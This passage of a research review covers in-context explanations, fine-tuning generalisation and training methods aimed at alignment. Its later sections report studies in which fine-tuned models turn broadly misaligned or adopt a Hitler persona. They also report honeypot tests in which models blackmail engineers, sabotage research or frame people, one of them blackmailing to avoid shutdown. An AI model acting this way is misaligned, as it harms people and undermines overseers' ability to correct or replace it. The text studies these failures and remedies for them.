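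The models' own explanations give further evidence that content matters. Dhaini and colleagues first had each model explain its original, wrong answers, then had it explain the correct ones. Replacing the first set of explanations with the second raised accuracy by about 18 points on Boolean expressions and 7 on whether one sentence follows from another, but lowered it by 3.5 on commonsense questions.

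So premise 3 only partly passes one of its tests. Wrong explanations reduce performance, which shows that models use their content. But the content of a correct explanation adds much less than the gains of more than 20 points suggest, because irrelevant explanations produce about half as much improvement.

The comparison also favours explanations because every prompt had six pairs, whatever its length. A Boolean expression with its answer takes about ten words, and GPT-4o mini's explanation adds an average of 44 more. Six explained pairs therefore take up about as much space as 32 pairs without explanations. Dhaini and colleagues did not test whether 32 unexplained pairs would have done as well.

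### Condensing explanations into a rule

The explanations so far each belong to one example. Avsian, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *FLEx*, instead turn explanations of a model's mistakes into a few general rules, which they put in front of every new question. The method works as follows:

1. Run the model on training questions, telling it to reason step by step, and collect its wrong answers.
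2. Represent each mistake by the model's internal state after it has read the question and its own wrong answer. Group similar mistakes with k-means clustering, which assigns each one to the nearest of k centres. The number of groups ranged from 4 to 11.
3. Take the mistake nearest the centre of each group and have a person explain what went wrong.
4. Show the model the question, its wrong answer and the explanation. If it still gets the question wrong, the person rewrites the explanation. After several failures, the person moves on to another mistake from the same group.
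5. Have GPT-4o mini write 50 summaries of the explanations that worked.
6. Choose one summary and add it to the prompt for all new questions.

The choice in step 6 doesn't involve running all 50 summaries on new questions. For each explained mistake i, let Δᵢ(f) be the change in the model's internal state when the prompt includes the explanation, and Δᵢ(s) the change when it includes the summary s. The method picks the summary with the highest value of

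Σ wᵢ × cos(Δᵢ(f), Δᵢ(s)), summed over the explained mistakes.

The cosine is 1 when the two changes point in the same direction. The weight wᵢ is the share of all mistakes that fall in group i, so common mistakes count for more. The method therefore searches for a summary that affects the model much as the individual explanations do.

One example comes from CounterBench, a set of questions about what would have happened under different conditions. In it, Blorn causes Fizo, and either of them causes Plim, which starts a chain that ends in Jext. Given that Plim has occurred, the model had to decide whether Jext would still occur without Fizo, and it answered no. According to the explanation, the model had wrongly assumed that Plim needed Fizo. In one of the summaries, this kind of correction became the rule that when a causal statement says "or", either condition is enough.

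### What the rules achieved

Avsian and colleagues tested 11 models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on CounterBench, GSM8K and ReasonIF. ReasonIF checks whether a model's reasoning follows an instruction, such as using only capital letters. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with telling the model to reason step by step.

| Added to the prompt, or done instead | CounterBench | GSM8K | ReasonIF |
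|---|---|---|---|
| Rules condensed from checked human explanations | +8.7 | +1.5 | +11.8 |
| The same explanations, not condensed | +2.2 | −6.0 | −2.3 |
| Rules from correct solutions, with no explanations | +0.3 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| Rules from unchecked explanations by GPT-4o mini | −2.5 | −8.3 | −0.5 |
| The most similar training question, with the model's correct solution | +5.6 | +3.2 | +8.1 |
| Majority vote over five answers | +4.0 | +3.6 | +0.1 |

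The method removes up to 83% of the errors that remain with step-by-step reasoning, according to the paper's abstract. That figure comes from Qwen 2.5 32B on ReasonIF, where its score rose from 78.3% to 96.3%. On average, the method removed 25% of the errors on CounterBench, 16% on GSM8K and 34% on ReasonIF. Larger models usually benefited more. For the smallest Qwen model, the method removed only 0.1% of the errors on GSM8K.

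Condensing the explanations into general rules helped on all three tasks. This may be because an explanation that begins "Your error is that you assumed" refers to a particular answer, and a model has to work out what it implies for a different question. That step seems to be very hard for small models. With the uncondensed explanations, the smallest Qwen model fell from 24.8% to 1.3% on GSM8K, while the 32-billion-parameter one did almost as well as it did with the rules.

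The result for GPT-4o mini's explanations is harder to interpret because they differed from the human ones in two ways. Another model wrote them, and nobody checked whether they corrected the mistake. The experiment can't show which difference mattered.

Some explanations described what the task's author meant, which the models could hardly have known otherwise. In one GSM8K problem, 88 dogs are in a park, 12 are running, and "half of them" are playing with toys. The model took half of the 12, but the official answer is half of the 88. In a ReasonIF example, the model wrote its answer in capitals but used a lower-case d in an equation, and the explanation was that the capitals rule applied to equations too. These corrections resemble telling a model that the hotel counts every noise complaint as urgent. They support premise 3 where it is most plausible, when the examples leave the intended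 rule unclear.

There is also some evidence that the rules help beyond the task they came from. Avsian and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 7B ten sets of CounterBench rules made from other models' mistakes, and nine improved its CounterBench score. All ten raised its accuracy on CLadder, another causal reasoning benchmark, but by no more than 2.4 points.

### Rules and examples together

The recommendation is to supply explanations alongside examples, so the most relevant comparison is between prompts with rules, a solved example, or both. Rules did better than a solved example similar to the question on CounterBench and ReasonIF, and worse on GSM8K. The solved example had the advantage of changing with each question, while the rules stayed the same. Very small models generally did better with the example.

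When the prompt already had a solved example, adding the rules raised accuracy by 2.2 points on CounterBench and by 0.1 or less on the other two tasks. Adding these gains to the figures in the table gives a combined gain of about 7.8 points on CounterBench, 3.3 on GSM8K and 8.1 on ReasonIF. On two of the three tasks, rules without an example therefore did better than rules with one. Avsian and colleagues used only one example per prompt, so several well-chosen examples might combine better with rules. But the result is evidence against assuming that two useful additions to a prompt will be more useful together.

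### Worked solutions for strong models

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, asked whether worked solutions still help newer models with mathematics. They tested open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of 5,000 harder competition problems. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, so the prompts differed only in their demonstrations.

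Eight worked solutions in the prompt raised measured accuracy on GSM8K mainly by teaching the models to end with the answer. The standard scoring program took the last number in the response as the answer, and models without worked solutions often wrote something after their boxed answer. When the researchers scored the boxed number instead, prompts without worked solutions scored highest. Under the original scoring, the examples still helped when the researchers replaced the questions and solutions with "xxx" and kept only the closing phrase, "So the answer is".

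Using the corrected scoring, Cheng and colleagues then tried several ways of choosing demonstrations and varied their number. Strong models usually did as well or better without demonstrations, and the few gains on GSM8K were about 0.2 points. Demonstrations with solutions written by stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, worked better than traditional ones but rarely beat having none. Weak or older models, such as Llama 2 7B and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, still gained significantly from demonstrations.

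The team concludes that strong models largely ignore the demonstrations. In most settings, accuracy barely fell when the team replaced half of the words in the solutions with "XXX" or put them in random order. But another of its results suggests that the models did respond to the demonstrations. A model that ignored them entirely would make the same mistakes with or without them. Llama 3.1 8B got 183 problems wrong without demonstrations and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 problems were in both sets. Adding the demonstrations therefore corrected 92 answers and made 91 others wrong.

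Worked solutions can lead to a wrong answer when a model copies too much from them. In an example from *From Harm to Help* (2025), the demonstration split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups that each added up to about 18, to make the difference between two four-digit numbers small. The new problem used the same digits for a different purpose, but the model assumed that its two groups also had to add up to 18. In another example, the demonstration turned an abstract rule into a list of forbidden pairs. The useful lesson was to write out such a list, but the model reduced a condition on three items to a condition on two.

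Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, report a related result for mathematics. They showed models wrong answers next to correct ones, with and without an explanation of the mistake. The models did better on average without the explanations. They also did better than when extra questions with correct answers replaced the wrong answers in the prompt. Seeing both answers may give a capable model enough information to find the mistake, while a written explanation may tie the model too closely to one case.

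### Whether these results conflict

The findings of Cheng and colleagues and Dhaini and colleagues are compatible, despite seeming opposed, because they use different baselines. Dhaini and colleagues found gains of more than 20 points over bare input-label pairs, while Cheng and colleagues compared worked solutions with an instruction to reason. When Dhaini and colleagues compared explained demonstrations with that instruction, the demonstrations also did worse on GSM8K, and the two strongest models gained little or nothing from them on Boolean expressions and sarcasm. Both studies found that weaker models benefit more.

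FLEx is different because Avsian and colleagues used the instruction to reason as their baseline and still found gains. However, FLEx adds rules rather than worked solutions. A strong model can already write a solution to a school problem, so another one adds little. Rules can provide information the model may lack, such as how a test's author uses "half of them" or which of the model's own habits lead to mistakes.

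Avsian and colleagues found that a single solved example raised Qwen 2.5 14B's accuracy on GSM8K from 91.6% to 94.4%, while Cheng and colleagues found no real benefit for models of that family. Format may explain this disagreement too. In the FLEx experiments, an answer counted as wrong if the model left out the required tags, and a solved example shows the model how to write them. Missing tags could also account for some of the small gain from rules on GSM8K, but they are less likely to explain the larger gains on the other tasks.

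Dhaini and colleagues, Avsian and colleagues, and Cheng and colleagues tested only models that do not reason at length by default. Many current models do. Any benefit from making a model reason should be smaller for models that already reason this way, but information that the model lacks should remain useful.

### What a prompt writer can infer

Before adding explanations to its examples, the hotel should try a model that reasons before answering, or tell its current model to do so. If the model then sorts the messages correctly, explaining why a collapsed guest is urgent will probably add nothing. Explanations are more likely to help with the hotel's own conventions, such as treating every noise complaint as urgent or leaving lost luggage until the morning.

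The staff can find which conventions to explain by collecting messages that the model has labelled wrongly. They could write a correction for each kind of mistake, check that it changes the model's answer, and then combine the corrections into a short set of rules. For example, several corrections about loud music, barking and slammed doors could become "Any complaint about noise is urgent, even if the guest is only asking a question." Checking each correction is quick and would catch those that make sense to the staff but don't change the model's answer. A correction can also fix one message but cause mistakes on others, so the finished rules also need testing on messages that the staff did not use to write them.

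If the hotel keeps a reason beside each example, it has to update the two together. Suppose the manager decides that requests for extra pillows are now urgent, and someone changes the label but leaves the reason as "Nobody comes to harm if the pillows arrive late." The explanation then contradicts the label, like the swapped explanations that hurt performance so much on Boolean expressions. Deleting the reason would be safer than leaving it there.

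The hotel should also test the rules without the examples, since examples sometimes add nothing to rules or make them less effective. To test the examples fairly, it should use more of them to fill the space the explanations would take. The rule about noise is 15 words, about as long as one more labelled message. That message might be from a guest who can hear a party next door, labelled "urgent". The model could still treat a barking dog as routine, which the rule forbids.

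## What fine-tuning on examples and facts generalises to

The hotel could fine-tune a model on its labelled messages and its noise rule instead of putting them in every prompt. Its prompts would be shorter and cheaper, but the model might generalise from this information differently than it would if the information were in the prompt. Models often fail to draw even simple inferences from facts they learned in fine-tuning. Yet fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can change a model's behaviour on subjects the examples don't cover.

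### Facts that work in only one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When they asked who directed "A Journey Through Time", the model could not name her. They use the term "reversal curse" for a model's failure to learn "B is A" when it learns "A is B" in training.

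The training data had 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, each in 30 paraphrases that kept that order. Other facts appeared in both orders, to show the model that the order can be reversed. The table shows how often GPT-3 gave exactly the right answer to new questions.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
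| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is lower partly because descriptions are harder to reproduce exactly than names. On reversed questions, GPT-3 gave the right name no higher a probability than it gave a random celebrity's name. Other model sizes and a larger dataset made no difference.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) traces the problem to next-word prediction. A language model treats the probability of a text as a product in which each word depends only on the words before it:

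p(x₁ … xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁).

Training on the sentence about Daphne Barrington makes the film's title more probable after her name. It does not directly make her name more probable after the title, because the product of probabilities has no term for her name in that position.

GPT-4 can easily reverse a fact given in its prompt, so it can use a relation such as "director of" in both directions. It doesn't do the same with facts it learns in training.

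The order of an instruction's wording can also affect whether a model learns to follow it. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on instructions to give a certain answer to a certain question. Accuracy was above 80% when the instructions put the question first, but below 7% when they put the answer first. A hotel that fine-tuned a model on its rules might therefore get better results with "If a guest complains about noise, answer urgent" than with "Answer urgent if a guest complains about noise".

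### The same facts in a prompt and in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with in-context learning in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the same documents in its prompt, then tested it on statements that followed from them. For the largest datasets, they included only one in eight documents in the prompt, because the documents repeated one another and very long prompts made the model perform worse.

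Besides Berglund and colleagues' celebrities, they used three datasets full of invented words, so that the model could not know the answers from pretraining:

- **Comparisons.** The model learned 100 statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had to choose whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp.
- **Syllogisms.** Each of 69 examples gave two statements from which a third follows. If all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, then all troff are yomp.
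- **A hierarchy of 110 categories.** The relations among these animals and objects came from the real world, but nonsense replaced every noun, verb and adjective. "Gruds are abmes" meant that dogs are mammals, and "abmes are rony" that mammals are warm-blooded. The model had to infer that gruds are rony.

The hierarchy resembles the rotated grid worlds of Patel and Pavlick because it keeps the relations and removes the familiar words. The wrong options in its test came from true statements about other categories, so a model could not identify the right option just from which words often occur together.

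The model answered nearly every question about the celebrities correctly when the documents were in its prompt, but almost none after fine-tuning. It had to pick one of four names, so guessing would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned model scored lower because it always preferred names that had followed a description in training. Fine-tuning had taught it which names could end such a sentence, much as demonstrations teach a label space. Its near-zero score therefore reflects this strong bias as well as a failure to make the inference.

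Putting the documents in the prompt had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning on the nonsense comparisons. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also lowered the score for documents in the prompt, which suggests that unfamiliar words make a long prompt harder to use. On syllogisms, fine-tuning did better than chance, perhaps because a few forms can be completed by association alone. Using the prompt did much better, since most forms can't be completed that way.

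In the hierarchy, fine-tuning produced some correct reversals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a coherent body of facts gives the model other ways to reach the answer. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" may get to "eagles are birds" by association rather than logic, because it has also learned that eagles have wings. The result still shows that the reversal curse is less absolute when a model has also learned related facts.

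The hardest test covered categories for which the documents gave only the parent category. A model told only that gruds are abmes had to infer everything else about gruds from what it knew about abmes. Premise 1 predicts something close to this kind of inference, but putting the documents in the prompt barely helped. This result is weaker evidence against the premise than it looks, because the prompts held only an eighth of the documents and some may have lacked the necessary fact.

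The advantage of prompting over fine-tuning also depends on the model and the number of examples. On some tests, including syllogisms, a smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning. When the task was to apply an invented procedure to mathematical expressions, prompting worked better with few examples, but fine-tuning improved steadily as the number of examples increased, while prompting results hardly changed.

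### Adding inferences to the training data

A model that can reverse a fact in its prompt can also write the reversal down. Lampinen and colleagues used this to improve fine-tuning, in a method they call augmentation:

1. Give a model each training sentence and ask for rephrasings and reversals. From "femp are more dangerous than glon", it can produce "glon are less dangerous than femp".
2. Put the whole training set in the prompt, followed by one of its documents, and ask for everything that follows from that document in light of the others.
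3. Fine-tune on the original documents together with these inferences.

Fine-tuning on the enlarged data did about as well as the prompt on the celebrities, and better on many of the other tests. The added data stated inferences that were already implicit in the documents, so fine-tuning could use them without any outside information.

Training worked best when the team split documents into single sentences. If a document states a fact and then rephrases it, the model can predict the second version from the first, so training on the second teaches it little.

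However, the model may not have learned how to infer from training on the inferences. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on two hierarchies and augmented the training data for only one, which did not help with the other. Even for the first hierarchy, they think augmentation worked on strict reversals, which can't be derived by chaining other facts, mostly because it added the test statements to the training data.

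They had more success when they trained the model to reason about what it knew before answering. They first showed it good examples of such reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. The skill carried over to the second hierarchy. On syllogisms, the model did about as well as one with all the documents in its prompt. It did much worse on strict reversals, where it had to think of a candidate, recall the facts about that candidate and check whether they fitted. It often made mistakes in checking.

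Another remedy is to change what the model predicts. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, hid parts of the training sentences and had models fill them in. After this training, BERT reversed 86% of the celebrity facts and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 reversed 45%, compared with almost none after ordinary training. Both figures fell to zero if training never hid the name that the reversed question asked for.

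The models' internal representations of a fact and its reversal were far apart, but they should have been close together if the models had formed one concept of each fact. In Gemma, a simple classifier could not tell whether a step from one fact led to its reversal or to an unrelated fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably stored two separate entries, though their test could have missed a more complicated link. A model that answers correctly about both "left" and "right" after training may likewise have learned each separately.

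### What fine-tuning does to the inputs

In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal difference between the two ways of learning. Each example was a pair of whole numbers below 100, labelled "Baz" or "Rud" depending on which side of a straight line it fell when plotted on a grid. Llama 3 8B received up to 200 examples of each label, either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data.

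The model's accuracy on new pairs was similar whether it was fine-tuned on the examples or given them in the prompt, but its internal representations differed. After fine-tuning, from the middle layers onwards, the representations of all the "Baz" inputs pointed in roughly one direction and those of all the "Rud" inputs in the opposite direction, with little left to distinguish one "Baz" input from another. With the examples in the prompt, the representations still reflected the particular numbers. Fine-tuning that changed far fewer weights reduced this collapse but did not prevent it.

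The collapse could explain why fine-tuned models are less flexible. A model fine-tuned on "urgent" and "routine" might represent a burst pipe and a heart attack almost identically. It could still sort messages, but it might struggle if the hotel later asked whether to call a plumber or an ambulance. The evidence is only correlational, though, and both methods generalised equally well on this task.

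Examples in the prompt also caused errors. Llama favoured rules based on which number was larger, even when the true dividing line ran at a different angle. When the example labels strictly alternated, it gave every new pair the same label, regardless of the numbers. The labels of the four demonstrations in the original hotel prompt also alternate, so a model could label the lift message "urgent" whatever its content.

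### Narrow examples that change behaviour broadly

In the experiments on facts, fine-tuning generalised too little. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that it can also generalise too much. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when answering questions that had nothing to do with code. They called this emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the fine-tuning used 6,000 examples.

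Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. In Nadaf's version of this test, an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes nonsense. According to Nadaf, Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected, and 6% of the time on a preregistered set of 48. Most answers were still normal, even on the eight selected questions, which are better known and make the effect look larger.

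*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets from the original study. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a computer security class. Neither made the model broadly misaligned.

The second control matters most here because the answers were the same. Betley and colleagues suggested that an assistant seems malicious if it gives insecure code unasked, but not if it supplies the code for a class. This resembles the Bayesian account of prompts, in that the training examples are evidence about what sort of assistant is writing, and the code is no longer evidence of malice once a stated purpose explains it.

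Examples can also suggest a more specific character. Dubiński and colleagues describe a dataset with 90 answers that match Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. All 90 questions specified the same unusual answer format, and the dataset also included 3,000 ordinary examples. After fine-tuning on this dataset, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question specified that format. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) mentions that training on even more harmless data, an outdated bird taxonomy, shifted a model's apparent identity.

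### Whether a concept carries the change

Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared models before and after such fine-tuning and found internal features that correspond to misaligned characters. One, which they call a toxic persona, controlled emergent misalignment most strongly.

Nadaf looked for this structure in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful training. Nadaf gave the model the same text twice, with a statement that its speaker was reckless in one case and cautious in the other. Because the text was the same, the difference between the model's internal states reflected who was supposed to be speaking. The differences in four unrelated subject areas overlapped 657 times as much as random directions would.

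Removing these directions from the model's activations throughout a harmful fine-tune lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing equally many random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is good evidence that the fine-tune drew on a concept the model already had. But the removal may have blocked more than the concept, because it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data.

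Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model takes on a new character. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each test question was from the training data in the model's internal representations. After fine-tuning, the nearer questions drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. A generally malicious assistant should give harmful answers regardless of this distance. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that internal states before fine-tuning predicted between 22% and 52% of the variation in alignment scores.

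For comparison, Li and colleagues told four models to be evil. The correlation with distance was −0.66 in one model and +0.69 in another, so distance mattered in both, but in opposite directions. Li and colleagues take the average of only −0.08 across the four models as a sign that a real change of persona does not depend on distance, but that average is misleading because it combines these opposite effects.

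Their results on format are harder to reconcile with a purely conceptual account. They rewrote bad medical advice as code that returned the same advice, and rewrote insecure code as advice. Changing only the format reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%, and data in the form of advice had the stronger effect. Malice is also not always a good description of the training data, since another dataset that causes emergent misalignment consists of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for recorder solos played out of tune.

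Response length can also matter. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the resulting misalignment, and more risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the team matched their lengths, the model could become misaligned again. Wang and colleagues report that a few hundred harmless examples restore alignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues' result suggests checking such findings with answers of equal length.

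These results don't rule out that models generalise from a concept. A question's distance from the training data may partly measure shared meaning, and a model could apply a concept more strongly to cases that resemble its training data. The kind of harm also depends on the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) reports that training on insecure code tends to produce models that seek control and violate privacy, while training on bad advice produces models that give more bad advice. The paper still describes the reason for the broad generalisation as an open question.

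### How far the stated purpose reaches

In the educational control, GPT-4.1 still became misaligned, and the stated purpose partly determined where the misalignment appeared. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the insecure code written for classes and confirmed that it answered ordinary questions normally. But when they told it that the answer was for teaching materials and for legitimate purposes only, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. One, to a question about gender roles, was that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code showed almost no such effect, and GPT-4o trained on the educational data gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time.

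In Nadaf's smaller model, the educational control did not reduce misalignment. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on plain insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. The stated purpose affected the first training step, which favoured misaligned answers slightly more for the plain version. That difference was about 7% of the effect the two versions shared, and it had disappeared from the model's answers by the end of training.

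A prompt can trigger misaligned behaviour from fine-tuning if it is related in meaning to the training data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. It also gave some misaligned answers to a person who wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry, whose main link to the recipes is the sea.

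In other cases the wording seems to matter more than the meaning. The team repeated the Hitler training with an added instruction, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", which gave the model another explanation for the answers. At test time, most of the resulting models nearly always called themselves Hitler when given that instruction and almost never did without it. Many also did so when given the opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character.

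If the hotel fine-tunes a model on messages that come with a stated purpose, it should therefore test the model with that purpose, with no stated purpose, and with the opposite purpose. A model that has understood the purpose should respond differently when given the opposite one, but a model that has learned only the wording may not.

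## Training on the reasons for a behaviour

In the experiments on insecure code, the user's request included the reason for writing the code. Researchers can also put reasons in the responses, so that the model learns to write them. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic used this kind of training to correct a fault in its Claude 4 models.

The fault appeared in honeypots, fictional scenarios where a model can advance its goals by acting unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. The misalignment rate is the percentage of runs in which the model acts unethically in this way.

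Almost all of Claude 4's training in good conduct consisted of ordinary conversations, whereas in the honeypots the model acted by itself, with tools such as email. Kutasov and colleagues think the model had not learned how to behave in this situation and fell back on what it knew from pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less in a sabotage scenario when the AI was called Claude than when it had another name.

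### Correct conduct with more and less ethical reasoning

The team first trained the model on scenarios similar to the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of these scenarios, and the team fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. The misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%.

The team then had Claude write new responses with an extra passage in its system prompt (the instructions that a developer puts before a conversation). The most effective passage it tried described an assistant that admits uncertainty, opposes deception and leaves final decisions to humans. The team deleted the passage before training, so the model had to learn to respond this way without it. The new responses contained more reasoning about ethics, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3%.

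| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like cases, correct conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like cases, correct conduct with more ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The rates are averages over the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests. The team repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset and got similar results, so differences in dataset size do not explain the drop from 15% to 3%.

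The reasons may not explain all of the difference either. Kutasov and colleagues quote from a response written without the extra passage. In it, an assistant at a ship-repair business refuses to sabotage a rival AI because doing so "would compromise my integrity". The transcripts behind the 15% figure therefore contained some reasons too, so the comparison is between less and more ethical reasoning.

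The extra passage may also have changed what the assistant did. In the printed example, an assistant that could have falsified performance data listed its ethical obligations, then planned to finish its urgent work, document the problem and object through proper channels. A model trained on such responses learns an alternative to the unethical act along with the arguments against it. To separate their effects, the team would have needed responses with the same plans but without the arguments.

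Another result suggests that the reasons in a response are not the only thing that matters. Kutasov and colleagues tested a passage telling the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. They report that misalignment fell more when they kept the passage in front of well-behaved responses during training than when they removed it. The passage added no ethical reasoning to the responses, but it gave the model practice at behaving well under pressure to misbehave.

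### Advice on other people's dilemmas

A model trained on test-like cases may learn to recognise the tests, so the team built a dataset in which the user, not the AI, faces the dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting round oversight, and asks the assistant what to do.

In one randomly chosen example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. Attacks are moving faster than staff can authorise a response, but an automatic response once cut off 47,000 customers. The assistant declines to name a threshold, because people who know the grid and can answer for the consequences need to make that choice. It then suggests ways to speed up approval and to limit automatic action to steps that staff can easily reverse.

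The team used Claude Sonnet 4 to write the dataset in six steps. Several steps use Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave.

1. Divide the constitution into sections that different prompts can cover.
2. Invent situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Draft the prompt.
4. Review the prompt and rewrite it, for example to remove background that a real user would leave out.
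5. Write a response, with an extra passage in the system prompt that encourages Claude to follow the constitution.
6. Review the whole conversation beside the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrite the response to fit that section as closely as possible.

Three million tokens of this advice reduced misalignment as much as 85 million tokens of cases resembling the test. Kutasov and colleagues say in their introduction that the misalignment rate fell to zero, but their results from removing individual steps imply that it fell to about 1%.

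Leaving out step 4 raised the rate to 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Leaving out step 6, the final rewrite, raised it to 19%. Sonnet 4 started at 22%, so the advice barely helped without that step. Sensible answers to ethical dilemmas were evidently not enough to lower the rate much. An extra passage in the system prompt had been enough to make the test-like cases effective, but it achieved little by itself here, perhaps because this dataset was about a tenth of the size and much less like the tests.

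Kutasov and colleagues think the advice works because it teaches ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. Step 6 is consistent with this, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning. Rewriting a response to fit the constitution could raise its quality by adding reasons, correcting bad advice, making the assistant more willing to leave decisions to people, or improving the writing. A fairer test would compare two equally careful rewrites of each response, one that kept the advice and its reasons and one that kept only the advice.

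After the training, the model behaved better in scenarios where it had tools and faced shutdown, although nothing in the dataset involved either. In one blackmail test before the training, the model called blackmail "an ethical gray area" and went ahead because shutdown would prevent it from pursuing its goal. After the training, it considered five options, including blackmail and spreading gossip about the engineer, and chose to accept the shutdown because the company's leaders had properly approved it.

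Premise 1 predicts this kind of generalisation, since a principle about respecting legitimate oversight applies both to a grid engineer and to an AI facing replacement. A simpler explanation is that the model learned the habit of comparing its options before acting. The printed response fits both explanations, but they would predict different answers to a dilemma where comparing options at length leads to the wrong answer unless the model also holds the principle.

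Training on advice also did better on tests less like the honeypots. The team compared models on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many kinds of misbehaviour, and the one trained on advice had the best overall score. Training on test-like cases lowered the honeypot rate but did not reduce misalignment on audits of this kind. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky because it makes the remaining problems harder to detect.

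The paper also compares two released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after training on test-like cases, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no training on test-like cases. The two models differ in many other ways, so the experimental models are better evidence.

### Teaching the principles through documents and stories

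The advice data still consists of conversations in which an assistant responds well. To teach the principles more directly, the team trained models on documents about Claude's constitution resembling those in pretraining data, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. It also wrote stories in which AIs behave admirably and the narration explains their decisions. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations.

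The models began with this training, and some fine-tuning on general conversations then made them usable as assistants. Training on a large set of documents with an emphasis on stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is higher than in the earlier experiments because these models had not been through Claude Sonnet 4's full training and because the figure covers only blackmail, so the 19% cannot be compared with the 1% for advice.

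When Kutasov and colleagues added about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, to the documents, blackmail and other honeypot failures fell by a further factor of between 1.3 and 3. They wrote many of the stories to show good mental health, with characters who set boundaries and handled self-criticism well. But they are unsure what made the stories work, and suggest that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work. If so, the stories could be changing the model's predictions of what an AI is like, much as harmful examples do in emergent misalignment, and the explanations in the narration could be unnecessary.

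The team also converted the documents into conversations by having Claude write a question that each document answered. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the conversations. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model learns facts mostly from documents during pretraining, and learns how an assistant behaves from conversations. Training on a conversation that contains unfamiliar facts might therefore teach it that assistants make things up.

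A model could also learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. The team found that models with better recall also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and blackmailed less often. However, the amount of document training varied among these models and could have improved all three measures separately. Models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and this gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

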